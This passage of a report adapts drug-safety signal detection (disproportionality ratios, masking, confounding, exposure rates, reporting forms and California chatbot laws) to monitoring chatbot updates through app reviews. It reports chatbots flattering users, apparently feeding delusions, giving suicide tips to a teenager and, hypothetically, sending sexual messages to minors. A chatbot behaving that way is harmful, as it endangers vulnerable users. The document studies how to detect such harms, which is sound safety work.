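| Without the login failure | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) | 152 of 38,000 (0.40%) | 3.0 |
| With the login failure | 24 of 6,000 (0.4%) | 152 of 38,000 (0.40%) | 1.0 |
| All login complaints removed from both sides | 24 of 1,980 (1.2%) | 152 of 37,620 (0.40%) | 3.0 |

The login complaints triple the version's number of reviews, which lowers its PRR from 3.0 to 1.0 and its IC to zero. Removing them restores the PRR to 3.0, but to identify them the analyst needs labels for the common kinds of ordinary complaint as well as for harms.

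The analysis has to exclude login complaints from the background as well as the foreground. Otherwise a surge of them in the background can create a false alert, through what Fusaroli and colleagues call background dilution. If a login failure in an earlier version brought in 19,000 extra reviews, the share of harm complaints in the background would fall from 0.40 to 0.27 percent, and a new version with the usual 0.40 percent would have a PRR of 1.5.

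### What removing a flood can get wrong

Cutroneo and colleagues advise removing competing reports from both cases and non-cases. For reviews, that means removing every login complaint, including those that also describe a harm. This loses some of the already scarce harm complaints, but keeping them can create a false alert.

Suppose version 8.2 is no more harmful than its predecessors. Harm complaints appear in 8 of its 2,000 ordinary reviews and in 16 of its 4,000 reviews about the login failure, which is 0.4 percent of each group. If the analyst removes only the 3,984 login reviews that mention no harm, 24 harm complaints remain among 2,016 reviews, and the PRR is 3.0. Removing all 4,000 login reviews gives the correct PRR of 1.0.

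Full removal can also discard real harm complaints. If 6 of the original 24 harm complaints also mentioned the login failure, removing them would lower the PRR from its true value of 3.0 to about 2.3. Some of the discarded complaints may also matter more than the rest. A person who depends on a companion chatbot and suddenly cannot reach it may be in real distress, but their review would be removed because it mentions logins. Someone should read the harm complaints that are removed, even though they no longer count towards the ratio.

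Removal also cannot recover complaints that nobody wrote. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a 2026 study of two cancer drugs, calls this problem "event competition". Infections dominate the reports on the combination, and people who report an infection may leave out other reactions. The researchers repeated their analysis without infection reports in every group they compared, which corrects the totals but does not recover the reactions that people left out. Similarly, a user who is angry about being locked out may not mention that the chatbot also gave bad advice.

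The analyst also chooses what to remove, and could try one category after another until an alert appeared. *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2013) describes a more disciplined approach, in which an algorithm finds the drug-event combinations that distort the rest, then runs a second analysis without them alongside the original. The researchers held the rate of spurious alerts from the second analysis at 1 percent. A chatbot team could decide in advance to remove any ordinary complaint that reaches, say, five times its usual share, and always publish both results.

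### How often masking matters

In drug databases, masking mostly affects certain events. *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* found that unmasking increased total alerts by only 3 percent. For a few events, such as rhabdomyolysis and heart attack, the increase was 25 to 50 percent, and alerts came one to two years sooner. *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect of disproportionality analyses* (2014) also concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. Maignen and colleagues add that nobody has fully assessed how many true signals unmasking reveals or how much time it saves.

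This distortion can be severe when it occurs. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a 2026 study of bone death outside the jaw, used 34 drugs that should be unrelated to the condition as controls. Their RORs should have been around 1, but all were lower, with a median of 0.16. A drug could therefore have had six times an unrelated drug's odds of being reported with the condition and still had an ROR of about 1. Reports on bone-strengthening drugs and on HIV drugs involved in lawsuits made up 58 percent of the cases. Removing them raised the median to 0.38, and removing steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

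An app's reviews are likely to resemble this extreme case more often than a drug database does. VigiBase covers thousands of drugs and events, so a flood of reports about one problem rarely affects more than a small part of it. But a single fault can account for two thirds of the reviews of an app version. A team should therefore check for masking with every new version. If the shares of all kinds of harm complaint fall in the same week, the cause is more likely to be a flood of other reviews than an improvement in everything at once.

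### Keeping only the bad reviews

Researchers who study complaints often exclude favourable reviews. Munira and Manikonda, for example, analyzed the text of only the one- and two-star reviews, about a quarter of their collection. This filter can hide a real increase in harm when versions are compared.

Suppose version 8.2 is unpopular for ordinary reasons, such as a confusing new layout, and half of its 2,000 reviews have one or two stars, compared with a quarter of the 38,000 earlier reviews. Also suppose that all the harm complaints are in these negative reviews.

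| Reviews kept | Version 8.2 | Earlier versions | PRR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) | 152 of 38,000 (0.4%) | 3.0 (1.96–4.60) |
| One and two stars only | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 152 of 9,500 (1.6%) | 1.5 (0.98–2.30) |

The filter keeps every harm complaint but removes the alert, because negative reviews are twice as common for the new version and this halves the PRR. The filter can also inflate the PRR. If version 8.2 fixed many bugs, so that only 250 of its 2,000 reviews were negative, the usual 8 harm complaints would make up 3.2 percent of its negative reviews. The PRR would be 2.0 even though the update did no additional harm.

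Drug researchers make the same mistake when they keep only serious reports. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, can damage the heart. Fusaroli and colleagues found 359 reports of heart failure with it in VigiBase, against 152 expected. When they kept only reports classed as serious, they found 261 against 291 expected, and the signal for a well-established side effect disappeared. A report can be classed as serious because of heart failure or because the patient has cancer, as people taking pembrolizumab do. Keeping only serious reports therefore removes many mild reports on other drugs but relatively few on pembrolizumab. Heart failure then makes up a larger share of the remaining background reports, which raises the expected number.

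Statisticians call a variable like seriousness a collider, because the product and the event both affect it. A star rating is also a collider, since a bad layout and a harmful answer both lower it. The same objection applies to any filter that depends on how the reviewer felt, including the sentiment program in the Replika study. Sentiment programs also select different reviews than star ratings do. The one Munira and Manikonda used classified some one- and two-star reviews as positive, and these tended to contain nostalgic phrases such as "used to love this".

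A team that cannot label every review can still use star ratings to decide which reviews to check for complaints, as long as it divides the complaint counts by the total number of reviews in each group. In the example, the rates are 24/2,000 and 152/38,000, and their ratio is the correct PRR of 3.0.

This shortcut still relies on people giving few stars when they describe a harm, which people who depend on a chatbot may not do. An invented five-star review might read, "She is all I need, I stopped seeing my friends and I talk to her until 4 a.m." A coder might well count this as harm, even though the writer is praising the app. Suppose version 8.2 has 16 such reviews and the earlier versions have 38. Counting them raises the totals to 40 of 2,000 reviews for version 8.2 and 190 of 38,000 for the earlier versions, and the PRR to 4.0. An analyst who read only negative reviews would get 1.5.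 Labelling a random sample of four- and five-star reviews would show whether such cases are common enough to matter.

The coding rules need to specify whether to count these reviews, because the reviewers are not complaining. One workable rule is to count any review that describes an injury or danger, whatever the reviewer thinks of the app, and to record the star rating separately.

### When versions have different users

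Even when every review is included, two versions may have different kinds of reviewers. This problem is called confounding. Confounding by age produced the false link between polio vaccine and poor growth.

A product that people use alongside the one under study can also distort the comparison. In VigiBase, Fusaroli and colleagues found 512 reports of cough with the blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide, against 455 expected. Doctors often prescribe it with ACE inhibitors, which are known to cause cough. When they excluded reports that mentioned ACE inhibitors, the researchers found 322 reports of cough, against 331 expected.

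Confounding can also hide a harm. Finasteride, a drug for prostate enlargement and hair loss, is used mainly by men, in whom breast cancer is rare. When finasteride was compared with all of VigiBase, there were 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, a difference that could be due to chance. When the comparison was limited to men, there were 47 reports against 1 expected. The drug's product information now includes breast cancer in men, although studies of patient registries have produced conflicting results on whether finasteride causes it.

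A chatbot's new version might have more early updaters, more teenagers or more paying users than the old one, or the developer might have released it in one country first. The standard remedy is stratification, which calculates an expected count for each group of reviews and then adds the counts up, as in the earlier adjustment for a version's age. Reviews are easy to group by language, because every review with text has one.

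In the next invented example, the developer released version 8.2 in Brazil first, so half of that version's reviews are in Portuguese. Harm complaints have always been more common in Portuguese reviews, perhaps because the chatbot gives worse advice in that language.

| Language | Earlier versions | Reviews of 8.2 | Expected complaints | Actual complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 of 36,000 (0.3%) | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
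| Portuguese | 44 of 2,000 (2.2%) | 1,000 | 22 | 21 |
| Total | 152 of 38,000 (0.4%) | 2,000 | 25 | 24 |

An analyst who ignored language would expect 8 complaints and get a ratio of 3.0. Calculating the expected number separately for each language and adding the two gives 25 complaints and a ratio of 0.96. The update has changed nothing, but the table shows a long-standing problem in Portuguese that deserves separate attention.

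The same calculation works for the app store, which separates iPhones from Android phones, and for the time since release, which partly accounts for early updaters. Combining several of these soon leaves too few complaints in each group. For example, three languages, two stores and four periods make 24 groups, and version 8.2 has only 24 harm complaints, or one per group on average.

### What stays uncontrolled

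Age and payment plan are harder to account for because reviews do not record them. Drug researchers often leave confounders out of their analyses for the same reason, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*.

Some reviewers mention an age, but grouping reviews by what they mention works badly. In the false link between insulin and stroke, a slight excess remained among reports that did not list diabetes, though it was small enough to be chance. Nearly everyone on insulin has diabetes, and many reports leave it out. Similarly, a review that mentions no age could still be about a minor. People are also more likely to give a child's age when something has gone wrong, so a group of reviews that mention children would contain an unusually high share of harm complaints.

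The analyst can at least estimate how much a missing factor could matter, using the earlier formula for a faulty model that reaches only some users. Suppose harm complaints are five times as common in minors' reviews as in adults', and minors write 10 percent of the old version's reviews and 20 percent of the new version's. The PRR would then be

(1 + 0.2 × 4) / (1 + 0.1 × 4) = 1.3

even if the update did no harm. To produce a PRR of 3.0, minors would have to write 80 percent of the new version's reviews, which is hard to believe after a routine update. Confounding by age is therefore a serious objection to a PRR of 1.3 and a weak one to a PRR of 3.0. But several differences can add to one another, and three independent ones of this size would give a PRR of 2.1.

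Only better data can correct these distortions. Early disproportionality analyses suggested that statins might cause amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, but an FDA investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increased risk. A chatbot's developer is better placed than most drug researchers because it may know which users pay and which are minors, and could compare the two versions within each group.

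### Harm to a small group of users

Dividing reviews into groups also helps find harms that affect only some people. The antibiotic ceftriaxone, for example, can cause hepatitis in older patients. VigiBase as a whole had 297 reports of hepatitis with ceftriaxone, fewer than the 350 expected, which suggests no problem. But there were 58 reports among patients aged 75 to about 85, compared with 34 expected, and 31 among those over 85, compared with 13 expected.

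Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020) describe the search that uncovered this link in *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*. They screened 15.4 million reports for drug-event pairs that stood out in one group of patients but not in the whole database. They grouped patients by age, sex, weight, pregnancy, illness and region, and found the risk in those aged 75 and over, whose bodies take longer to eliminate the drug. Another VigiBase study, *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males*, found that a link between amoxicillin-clavulanic acid and aseptic meningitis, an inflammation around the brain, stood out in males but not overall.

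An invented chatbot example works the same way. An update makes the answers in Spanish dangerous and leaves the other languages as they were.

| Reviews | New version | Earlier versions | PRR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 of 500 (2.0%) | 8 of 2,000 (0.4%) | 5.0 (1.98–12.6) |
| Other languages | 38 of 9,500 (0.4%) | 144 of 36,000 (0.4%) | 1.0 (0.70–1.43) |
| All | 48 of 10,000 (0.48%) | 152 of 38,000 (0.4%) | 1.2 (0.87–1.66) |

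The overall PRR would not trigger an alert. Stratification would not help either, because it combines the groups into one adjusted figure, which here is also 1.2. The analyst has to look at the Spanish reviews separately. The European Medicines Agency reported in its 2017 guidance that separate analyses of subgroups consistently performed better than stratified ones, and that age and region were among the most promising ways to divide drug reports. It also cautioned that small databases may not benefit, and most apps' reviews would fall into that category.

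Looking at more groups adds comparisons, which produce more false alerts. Tracking 20 kinds of complaint in 10 languages takes 200 comparisons for every version. Sandberg and colleagues required the lower end of a 99.9 percent interval to show an excess in the group, and the ratio of observed to expected reports to be at least twice as high in the group as in the rest of the database. With 99.9 percent intervals, 200 comparisons would produce about 0.1 false alerts, compared with up to five with the usual 95 percent intervals. The Spanish reviews would still qualify, but only just, because their 99.9 percent interval runs from 1.06 to 24.

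Even under these strict rules, Sandberg and colleagues found only seven of the 354 drug alerts they assessed worth communicating. Some of the rest had simple explanations. For example, men and women took one drug for different diseases, and one country had probably been monitoring a particular drug closely. Before blaming the update for the Spanish complaints, a chatbot team should check whether a Spanish-language influencer had recently criticised the app, and whether related kinds of complaint had also increased in Spanish.

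Many people would most want to monitor harms to minors, but reviews rarely give the ages needed to calculate a separate PRR for them. If an update led a chatbot to send sexual messages only to teenagers, and teenagers wrote 5 percent of the reviews, their complaints could easily be too few to change the overall PRR. Reading every review that mentions both a child and a harm makes more sense, whether or not the numbers have changed.

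## Who writes reviews, and how many people were exposed

The corrections described so far work only on complaints that people wrote. They cannot account for people who were harmed but did not write because they did not notice, did not mind or were in no state to do so. They also do not show how many people used each version, and without that number it is easy to mistake a change in the share of complaints for a change in risk.

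### Why people write

People file drug side-effect reports when they suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient. The sender is often a clinician who has examined the patient, and an assessor can write back to ask for dates or test results. App stores instead ask users for their opinion of a product. Users praise the app, warn other people or plead with the developer to bring back an old version, as many Character AI reviewers did. They mention harm only if they think it belongs in a product rating. A user who notices a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer and doesn't take it may write only "often wrong" and give three stars.

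Some people also report harmful responses that they set out to provoke. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) discusses the social media posts that followed the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Some came from users who had deliberately tried odd or dangerous prompts to see what the model would approve. Such posts can reveal a real fault, but they do not show that anyone was hurt. Coders should label such reviews separately and exclude them from the count of harm complaints.

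### Harms that users enjoy

People rarely complain about something they like, and a man who believes a chatbot has revealed his secret mission has no reason to warn others about it. Users liked the GPT-4o update in A/B tests before its release, although it encouraged some of them to act rashly.

A harm of this kind can grow while complaints about it fall. In the following invented example, an update makes a chatbot more flattering. The chatbot then harms twice as many people as before, but fewer of them recognise the harm, and the rest write more praise.

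| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People harmed by flattery | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Of those, the fraction who recognise it and write | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harm complaints | 40 | 20 |
| All reviews | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of harm complaints | 0.40% | 0.17% |

The PRR is 0.42, so the new version looks much safer than the old one. Dividing by the number of users does not help, because complaints per user have halved too. An analyst would need evidence that does not depend on users' judgement, such as the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of test messages.

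However, users did notice the flattery in April 2025, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Dai and colleagues think word of the problem spread unusually easily because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or outrageous screenshots. Likes and reposts on Twitter then served as a crude tally of complaints.

At about the same time, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to feed "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had been going on for weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them. The threads led to magazine and newspaper features but no comparable public action by OpenAI. Dai and colleagues suggest that individual Reddit stories were less persuasive evidence of a pattern, though they also accept that the problem was probably harder to fix than one that a rollback could solve. App reviews have no reposts, and a delusion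 that builds up over weeks is unlikely to produce a burst of reviews.

### Harms that other people notice

Relatives may notice a user's delusion or growing dependence before the user does. In medicine, the British Yellow Card scheme accepts reports from carers as well as from patients, clinicians and companies, according to *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports*.

A relative can also write an app review, but the version number will then be misleading because it comes from the relative's phone. The invented reviewer whose sister skipped her tablets may have version 7.4 while the sister had 7.2. A father who installs the app only to leave a warning will probably get the newest version, and his complaint will count against it whichever version his son used. Most of these errors shift complaints towards the latest release, so they can produce false alerts.

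Coders can reduce this error by marking second-hand accounts and treating the app version as unknown. If 6 of the 24 harm complaints about version 8.2 came from relatives, and none of the earlier complaints did, excluding them would lower the PRR from 3.0 to about 2.3. Someone should still read the excluded complaints, since they may describe the most serious cases.

### Harms after which nobody writes

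People who have died or are in hospital do not review apps. Others may be ashamed of what happened or simply delete the app. Such cases tend to become known through other sources, if at all. For example, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

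Drug reporting misses most cases as well. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives an estimate that people in Britain report only 10 percent of serious reactions and 2 to 4 percent of others. By that estimate, serious reactions are at least two and a half times as likely to be reported as others, partly because doctors treat them. With chatbot reviews, serious harms could be less likely to be reported than mild ones, because the people worst affected are the least able to write a review and no doctor writes one for them.

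A version with no complaints of a serious harm may still have harmed many people. If one case in 1,000 leads to a review, an update that harmed 500 people would produce no reviews of that harm about 61 percent of the time.

### What patients notice and clinicians miss

The best evidence that laypeople can be good reporters comes from drug safety. A literature review cited in *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that 11 to 35 percent of the reactions patients reported were missing from clinicians' voluntary reports, and 5.6 to 66 percent were missing from medical records. Patients also said more about how severe their symptoms were and how they affected daily life.

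*Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a British comparison of 5,180 patient reports with 20,949 from health professionals, sent to the Yellow Card scheme between October 2005 and September 2007. The typical patient report listed more suspected reactions than the typical professional report and described them in more detail. The two groups classed similar proportions of reports as serious but reported different drugs and reactions, so patients were adding information to what health professionals had sent.

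This is a good reason to take users' complaints seriously, but it applies only partly to app reviews. The patients in these studies were answering a form that asked about side effects. They could also recognise nausea or a rash for themselves, whereas someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may still think the decision was good. Even with drugs, many people in 15 Canadian interviews summarised in *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* were unsure whether their symptoms came from a medicine, and only two had used the national reporting system.

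Reviews should work best for detecting harms that users can recognise during the conversation, such as unwanted sexual messages, insults or plainly dangerous advice. The Replika complaints were of this kind. Dependence, delusion and manipulation are harder for users to recognise, so a PRR near 1 is very weak evidence that an update did not increase them.

### When fewer reviews look like more harm

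Unlike drug analysts, a chatbot company knows how many people used each version each day, so it can answer questions that it couldn't answer from reviews alone.

In an invented example, a chatbot gets 10,000 reviews in the four weeks before an update and 4,000 in the four weeks after it, with 40 harm complaints in each period. The PRR is 1.0% / 0.4% = 2.5, with an interval from 1.62 to 3.87, and chi-square with Yates's correction is 17. All the usual rules would produce an alert.

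Two different events could explain these figures. The update may have fixed a bug that crashed the app, so that 6,000 people no longer had a reason to complain about it. Or it may have driven away 60 percent of users and made the chatbot more dangerous for those who stayed.

| | Before the update | After, if crashes stopped | After, if users left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
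| Reviews | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm complaints | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| PRR | | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Harm complaints per 100,000 users | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Both columns have the same PRR but different rates per user. If the crashes stopped, the rate ratio is 1.0 (interval 0.65 to 1.55) and the alert was false, although 40 complaints on each side are too few to rule out a 50% increase. If the users left, the ratio is 2.5 and the alert was correct.

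An analyst without usage figures could try removing all crash complaints from both periods, as in the test for masking. This brings the PRR back to 1.0 in the first example, but it fails when the missing reviews were ordinary praise. An analyst with usage figures can use the rate per user without assuming which reviews disappeared.

### What a rate per user still gets wrong

The rate of harm complaints per user is the risk of harm multiplied by the chance that a harmed user writes a review, so it can change even when the risk doesn't. If an event multiplies harm complaints by *h* and other reviews by *k*, the PRR changes by a factor of about *h*/*k*, as before, but the rate per user changes by a factor of *h*.

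The two measures fail in different circumstances, so a company should calculate both. Suppose a new rating prompt doubles reviews of every kind, including harm complaints. The PRR correctly stays at 1.0, but the rate per user doubles. If only the PRR rises, the change is probably in the other reviews. If only the rate rises, people have probably become more willing to write reviews of all kinds. If both rise, neither explanation is enough, though a news story about the harm could still be responsible, because it raises *h* alone.

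The company must also choose whether to measure exposure in users or user-days. Suppose a million people used the old version for 28 days each and made 40 harm complaints. A million people have used the new version for seven days each so far and made 20. Per user, the new version has half the old rate. But the old version had 28 million user-days, or 1.4 complaints per million, and the new one has had 7 million, or 2.9 per million. Per user-day, the rate has doubled, with an interval for the ratio of 1.17 to 3.42.

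Hours of conversation may be an even better measure of exposure for a harm that depends on heavy use. If fixing the crashes doubled the time people spent with the chatbot while complaints stayed at 40, the rate per hour would halve but the rate per user would stay the same. It makes sense to report both, because the rate per user is the one that matters for the number of people hurt.

### What outsiders can estimate

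Outsiders have much less data on exposure. Google Play shows a running total of installs in broad bands. An app marked "10M+" has between 10 and 50 million installs, so 40 complaints could mean 0.8 to 4 per million installs. The total covers all versions and still counts people who have deleted the app or stopped using it. Apple's store shows no download figure.

Dai and colleagues describe the same limit in a study of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and an observer could have seen the increase almost as it happened. But without usage data, the observer could not have told from the posts how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the increase.

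An outsider can at least compare complaints per day as well as their share. Two successive versions of an established app usually have similar numbers of users, so the ratio of daily counts is close to the rate ratio. In the example it is 1.0, against a PRR of 2.5. If the complaint rate had really risen 2.5-fold while the daily count stayed flat, 60 percent of the users would have had to leave within a few weeks, and there would probably be other signs of that, such as a fall in the store's rankings. Daily counts are a poor guide for a new app that is growing quickly.

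### Few people stay on the old version

Many patients still take an older drug for years after a newer one appears, so researchers have a large group to compare over the same period. Automatic updates move most chatbot users to the new version within days, which leaves few on the old version for comparison.

Suppose a chatbot has a million daily users, and 30 percent of those still on the old version update each day. About 82,000 remain on it after a week, and fewer than 7,000 after two weeks. Users of the old version add up to only about 2.3 million user-days after the release, however long the analyst waits. At the usual rate of 40 complaints per 28 million user-days, that comes to about three complaints.

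Three complaints are too few to confirm even a large change. If the update doubled the risk, the new version would have about 73 complaints in four weeks, but the interval for the rate ratio of 2.0 would run from 0.67 to 6.0.

The random split suggested earlier would give a better comparison. If the developer held the update back from half of its users for four weeks, each half would have 14 million user-days. With 20 complaints on the old version and 40 on the new one, the interval for the same ratio would be 1.17 to 3.42, enough for an alert. The drawback is that half the users would wait a month for useful fixes, and nobody would want to hold back a repair to something dangerous. For a change of model on the servers, the company can assign users at random without involving the app store, but it has to know which group each complainant was in. Store reviews are not linked to chatbot accounts,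 so the company would need reports made inside the app.

### One review per person

A drug database accumulates reports, so a patient who has a rash in March and a seizure in June can be the subject of two cases. App stores keep only one review per person and let that person edit it, so a download of current reviews is closer to an opinion poll of past reviewers than to a record of events.

As a result, a lasting harm seems to fade. Suppose the same fault harms 60 people who are all willing to write about it. Forty write while they have version 7.3, and the other 20 write after the move to 7.4. New complaints have halved, but all 60 people are still being harmed. The first 40 have already used their one review, and few will edit it just to say that nothing has changed.

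Edits also change the counts for earlier versions. In another invented example, versions 7.9 and 8.0 each have 10,000 reviews with 40 harm complaints, so the PRR is 1.0. Then 100 people who had complained about crashes and other faults in 7.9, 20 of them also about harm, replace their reviews with thanks for fixing the crashes. If the store now gives those reviews the newer tag, version 7.9 has 20 harm complaints in 9,900 reviews and version 8.0 has 40 in 10,100. The PRR rises to 2.0, and its interval of 1.15 to 3.35 no longer includes 1, even though nobody has reported a new harm.

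Saved copies of the reviews solve the second problem, but they cannot recover another complaint that the user never made. A drop in new complaints is therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed a fault.

### What a dedicated channel would record

Dai and colleagues propose an alternative called aggregated individual reporting. People report bad experiences with a particular AI system, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. In one of their speculative examples, ChatGPT users send transcripts with notes to OpenAI, and evidence that a new model is dangerously sycophantic leads to a rollback. The researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI in June 2026.

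The form could start from the contents of a drug report. Assessors must consider other possible explanations for the event, according to *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*. Dai and colleagues add options that suit chatbots, including transcripts and reports about a long series of conversations. They give the example of someone whose partner the model has been calling a "chosen one" for two weeks. A form that combined these ideas with the needs of version monitoring might look like this.

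| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Whether the reporter is the user, a relative, a clinician or someone else | Separating first-hand from second-hand accounts |
| Dates of the conversations and of the report | Matching the complaint to a model, and measuring delay |
| App version, model and instructions, filled in automatically from the user's account | Ending the guesswork about what was running |
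| The messages concerned, if the user agrees | Checking what the chatbot said |
| One answer or a pattern over weeks | Finding dependence and delusion |
| Age group and language | Finding harms to particular groups |
| What happened to the person, and any treatment | Judging seriousness |
| Earlier illness, medicines and other possible causes | Testing other explanations |
| Whether the problem stopped after a break or a model change | Dechallenge |
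| How the reporter heard about the channel | Detecting surges caused by publicity |
| A case number and a way to reply | Asking questions, and adding details without creating duplicates |

The channel should accept several reports from one person. The company would also need to supply user-days for each model, by date and age group, because better reports alone would not provide a denominator for calculating rates.

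It is worth asking people their age and sex. When doctors first noticed heart muscle inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, they discussed it as a general problem. Later analysis of reports to VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, indicated that the increased risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking down the reports by group from the start could have confirmed this sooner.

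Someone also has to add up the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement or legislation. Replies to app reviews have the same weakness, since a developer can answer every complaint without anyone counting how many there are.

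A dedicated reporting form would not remove bias. People may not know it exists, may find it tiresome or may flood it with reports in a campaign, and users who enjoy a harmful chatbot will not fill it in. For those users, the form would help mainly by letting relatives and clinicians report.

A company that monitors its own chatbot knows when each model was live and can withdraw a bad one, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it has little data beyond the reports, and many such projects close when their grants end. A reasonable compromise would be for an outside body to receive the reports and for the law to require companies to supply model dates and usage figures.

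Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), recommend requiring companies to report a narrow set of severe events and inviting voluntary reports of lesser ones. They fear that a broad requirement would discourage participation or overwhelm the system with poor data. Starting with a narrow set would make version monitoring harder, because severe events are rare and most of the reports needed to detect a change would have to be voluntary.

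### Channels and duties in force

The American Medical Association has asked Congress for something close to drug reporting for chatbots used for mental health. In letters that Medical Economics dates to 22 April 2026, it urged safeguards that include continuing safety monitoring and the reporting of adverse events, according to *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*. Its chief executive, Whyte, argues in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait* that monitoring must continue after launch because the systems keep changing. The letters do not specify a reporting form, a list of events or a denominator.

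Individual states have moved faster. US legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). In California, developers and members of the public can already confidentially report "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models through a portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page by Cal OES, the governor's emergency office.

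Few chatbot harms would qualify under the law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists the incidents covered: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after loss of control of a model. A chatbot that persuaded one person to stop taking heart tablets would not normally fit any of these, even if the person died. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the law requires the form to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the model version or the age of the person harmed.

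Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, according to McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries once a year, but these will be too infrequent and not detailed enough to compare updates that arrive every few weeks.

A separate Californian law on companion chatbots, already in force, will require operators from 1 July 2027 to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how often they referred users to crisis services (JD Supra, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*). These counts do not depend on anyone writing a review. To show a change after an update, they would need to be broken down by model and divided by user-days, because a yearly total cannot show one. Even then, a rise might mean only that the chatbot had become better at recognising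 a crisis.

SB 1119, the law named after Adam Raine that California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes further in some respects. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to set up a public mechanism for third parties, such as relatives, to report incidents directly to them. GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, a summary checked on 15 September, lists yearly risk assessments, confidential independent audits and, from 2028, a public report on the audits by the attorney general, but no such mechanism.

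## Checking an alert and measuring whether the monitoring works

After an alert, the monitoring team has to find out whether the update actually harmed people. It should begin with the cheapest checks, because many alerts have an ordinary explanation:

1. Read every complaint behind the alert, along with a sample of complaints from the background.
2. Look for copied text, bursts of reviews from one source, and recent news stories about the harm.
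3. Recalculate the ratio with the other backgrounds chosen in advance, and without any flood of unrelated complaints.
4. Look for evidence outside the reviews, mainly by testing the chatbot.

If even one credible review describes a danger to life, the team should test the chatbot the same day and do the rest afterwards.

### Reading the complaints

One person can read the 24 harm complaints about version 8.2 in half an hour. For each one, the reader checks whether it describes an incident, whether it happened to the reviewer, and whether the trouble began after the update. Fusaroli and colleagues point out that disproportionality analysis usually ignores how long an event took to appear, whether larger doses made it worse, and whether it was reversible. Reviewers sometimes mention these details, for instance by writing that the chatbot "was fine until last week".

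Reading the reports behind an alert can reveal a harmless explanation for even a very large ratio. VigiBase holds 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, an inherited disease that causes swelling, with the drug lanadelumab, when 0.6 would be expected. But doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for hereditary angioedema, so many of these reports probably list the patient's original illness as a side effect. Complaints about self-harm could mislead in the same way. Someone who was already suicidal and turned to the chatbot for help might write, "I told it I wanted to die and it gave me a phone number." A classifier could easily count that review as a report of the chatbot encouraging self-harm.

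The analyst will reject some complaints, and has to be equally strict with complaints about version 8.2 and background complaints. Suppose 8 of the 24 complaints about version 8.2 do not describe an incident. If the analyst removes those 8 but leaves the 152 background complaints unread, the PRR falls from 3.0 to 2.0. But if a third of the background complaints would have failed the same test, the correct PRR is still 3.0. A simple safeguard is to mix the two sets, hide the dates and version numbers, and give them to someone who does not know which version triggered the alert.

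If the alert is still there after this check, the team can try the other backgrounds. The earlier example of canagliflozin and kidney injury showed that changing the background can be enough to cast doubt on a signal. Settling whether that signal was real took evidence from outside the reports. According to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, later studies suggested that drugs of this class may even protect the kidneys.

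### When good cases outweigh the count

A strong set of cases can also justify an investigation when the statistics show no excess of reports. VigiBase has 31 reports of the asthma drug montelukast with photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to sunlight. That is fewer than the 37 expected, and Fusaroli and colleagues found no excess in any subgroup they considered. Yet the Uppsala Monitoring Centre had identified photosensitivity as a signal for the drug in 2009, when only 16 cases were available.

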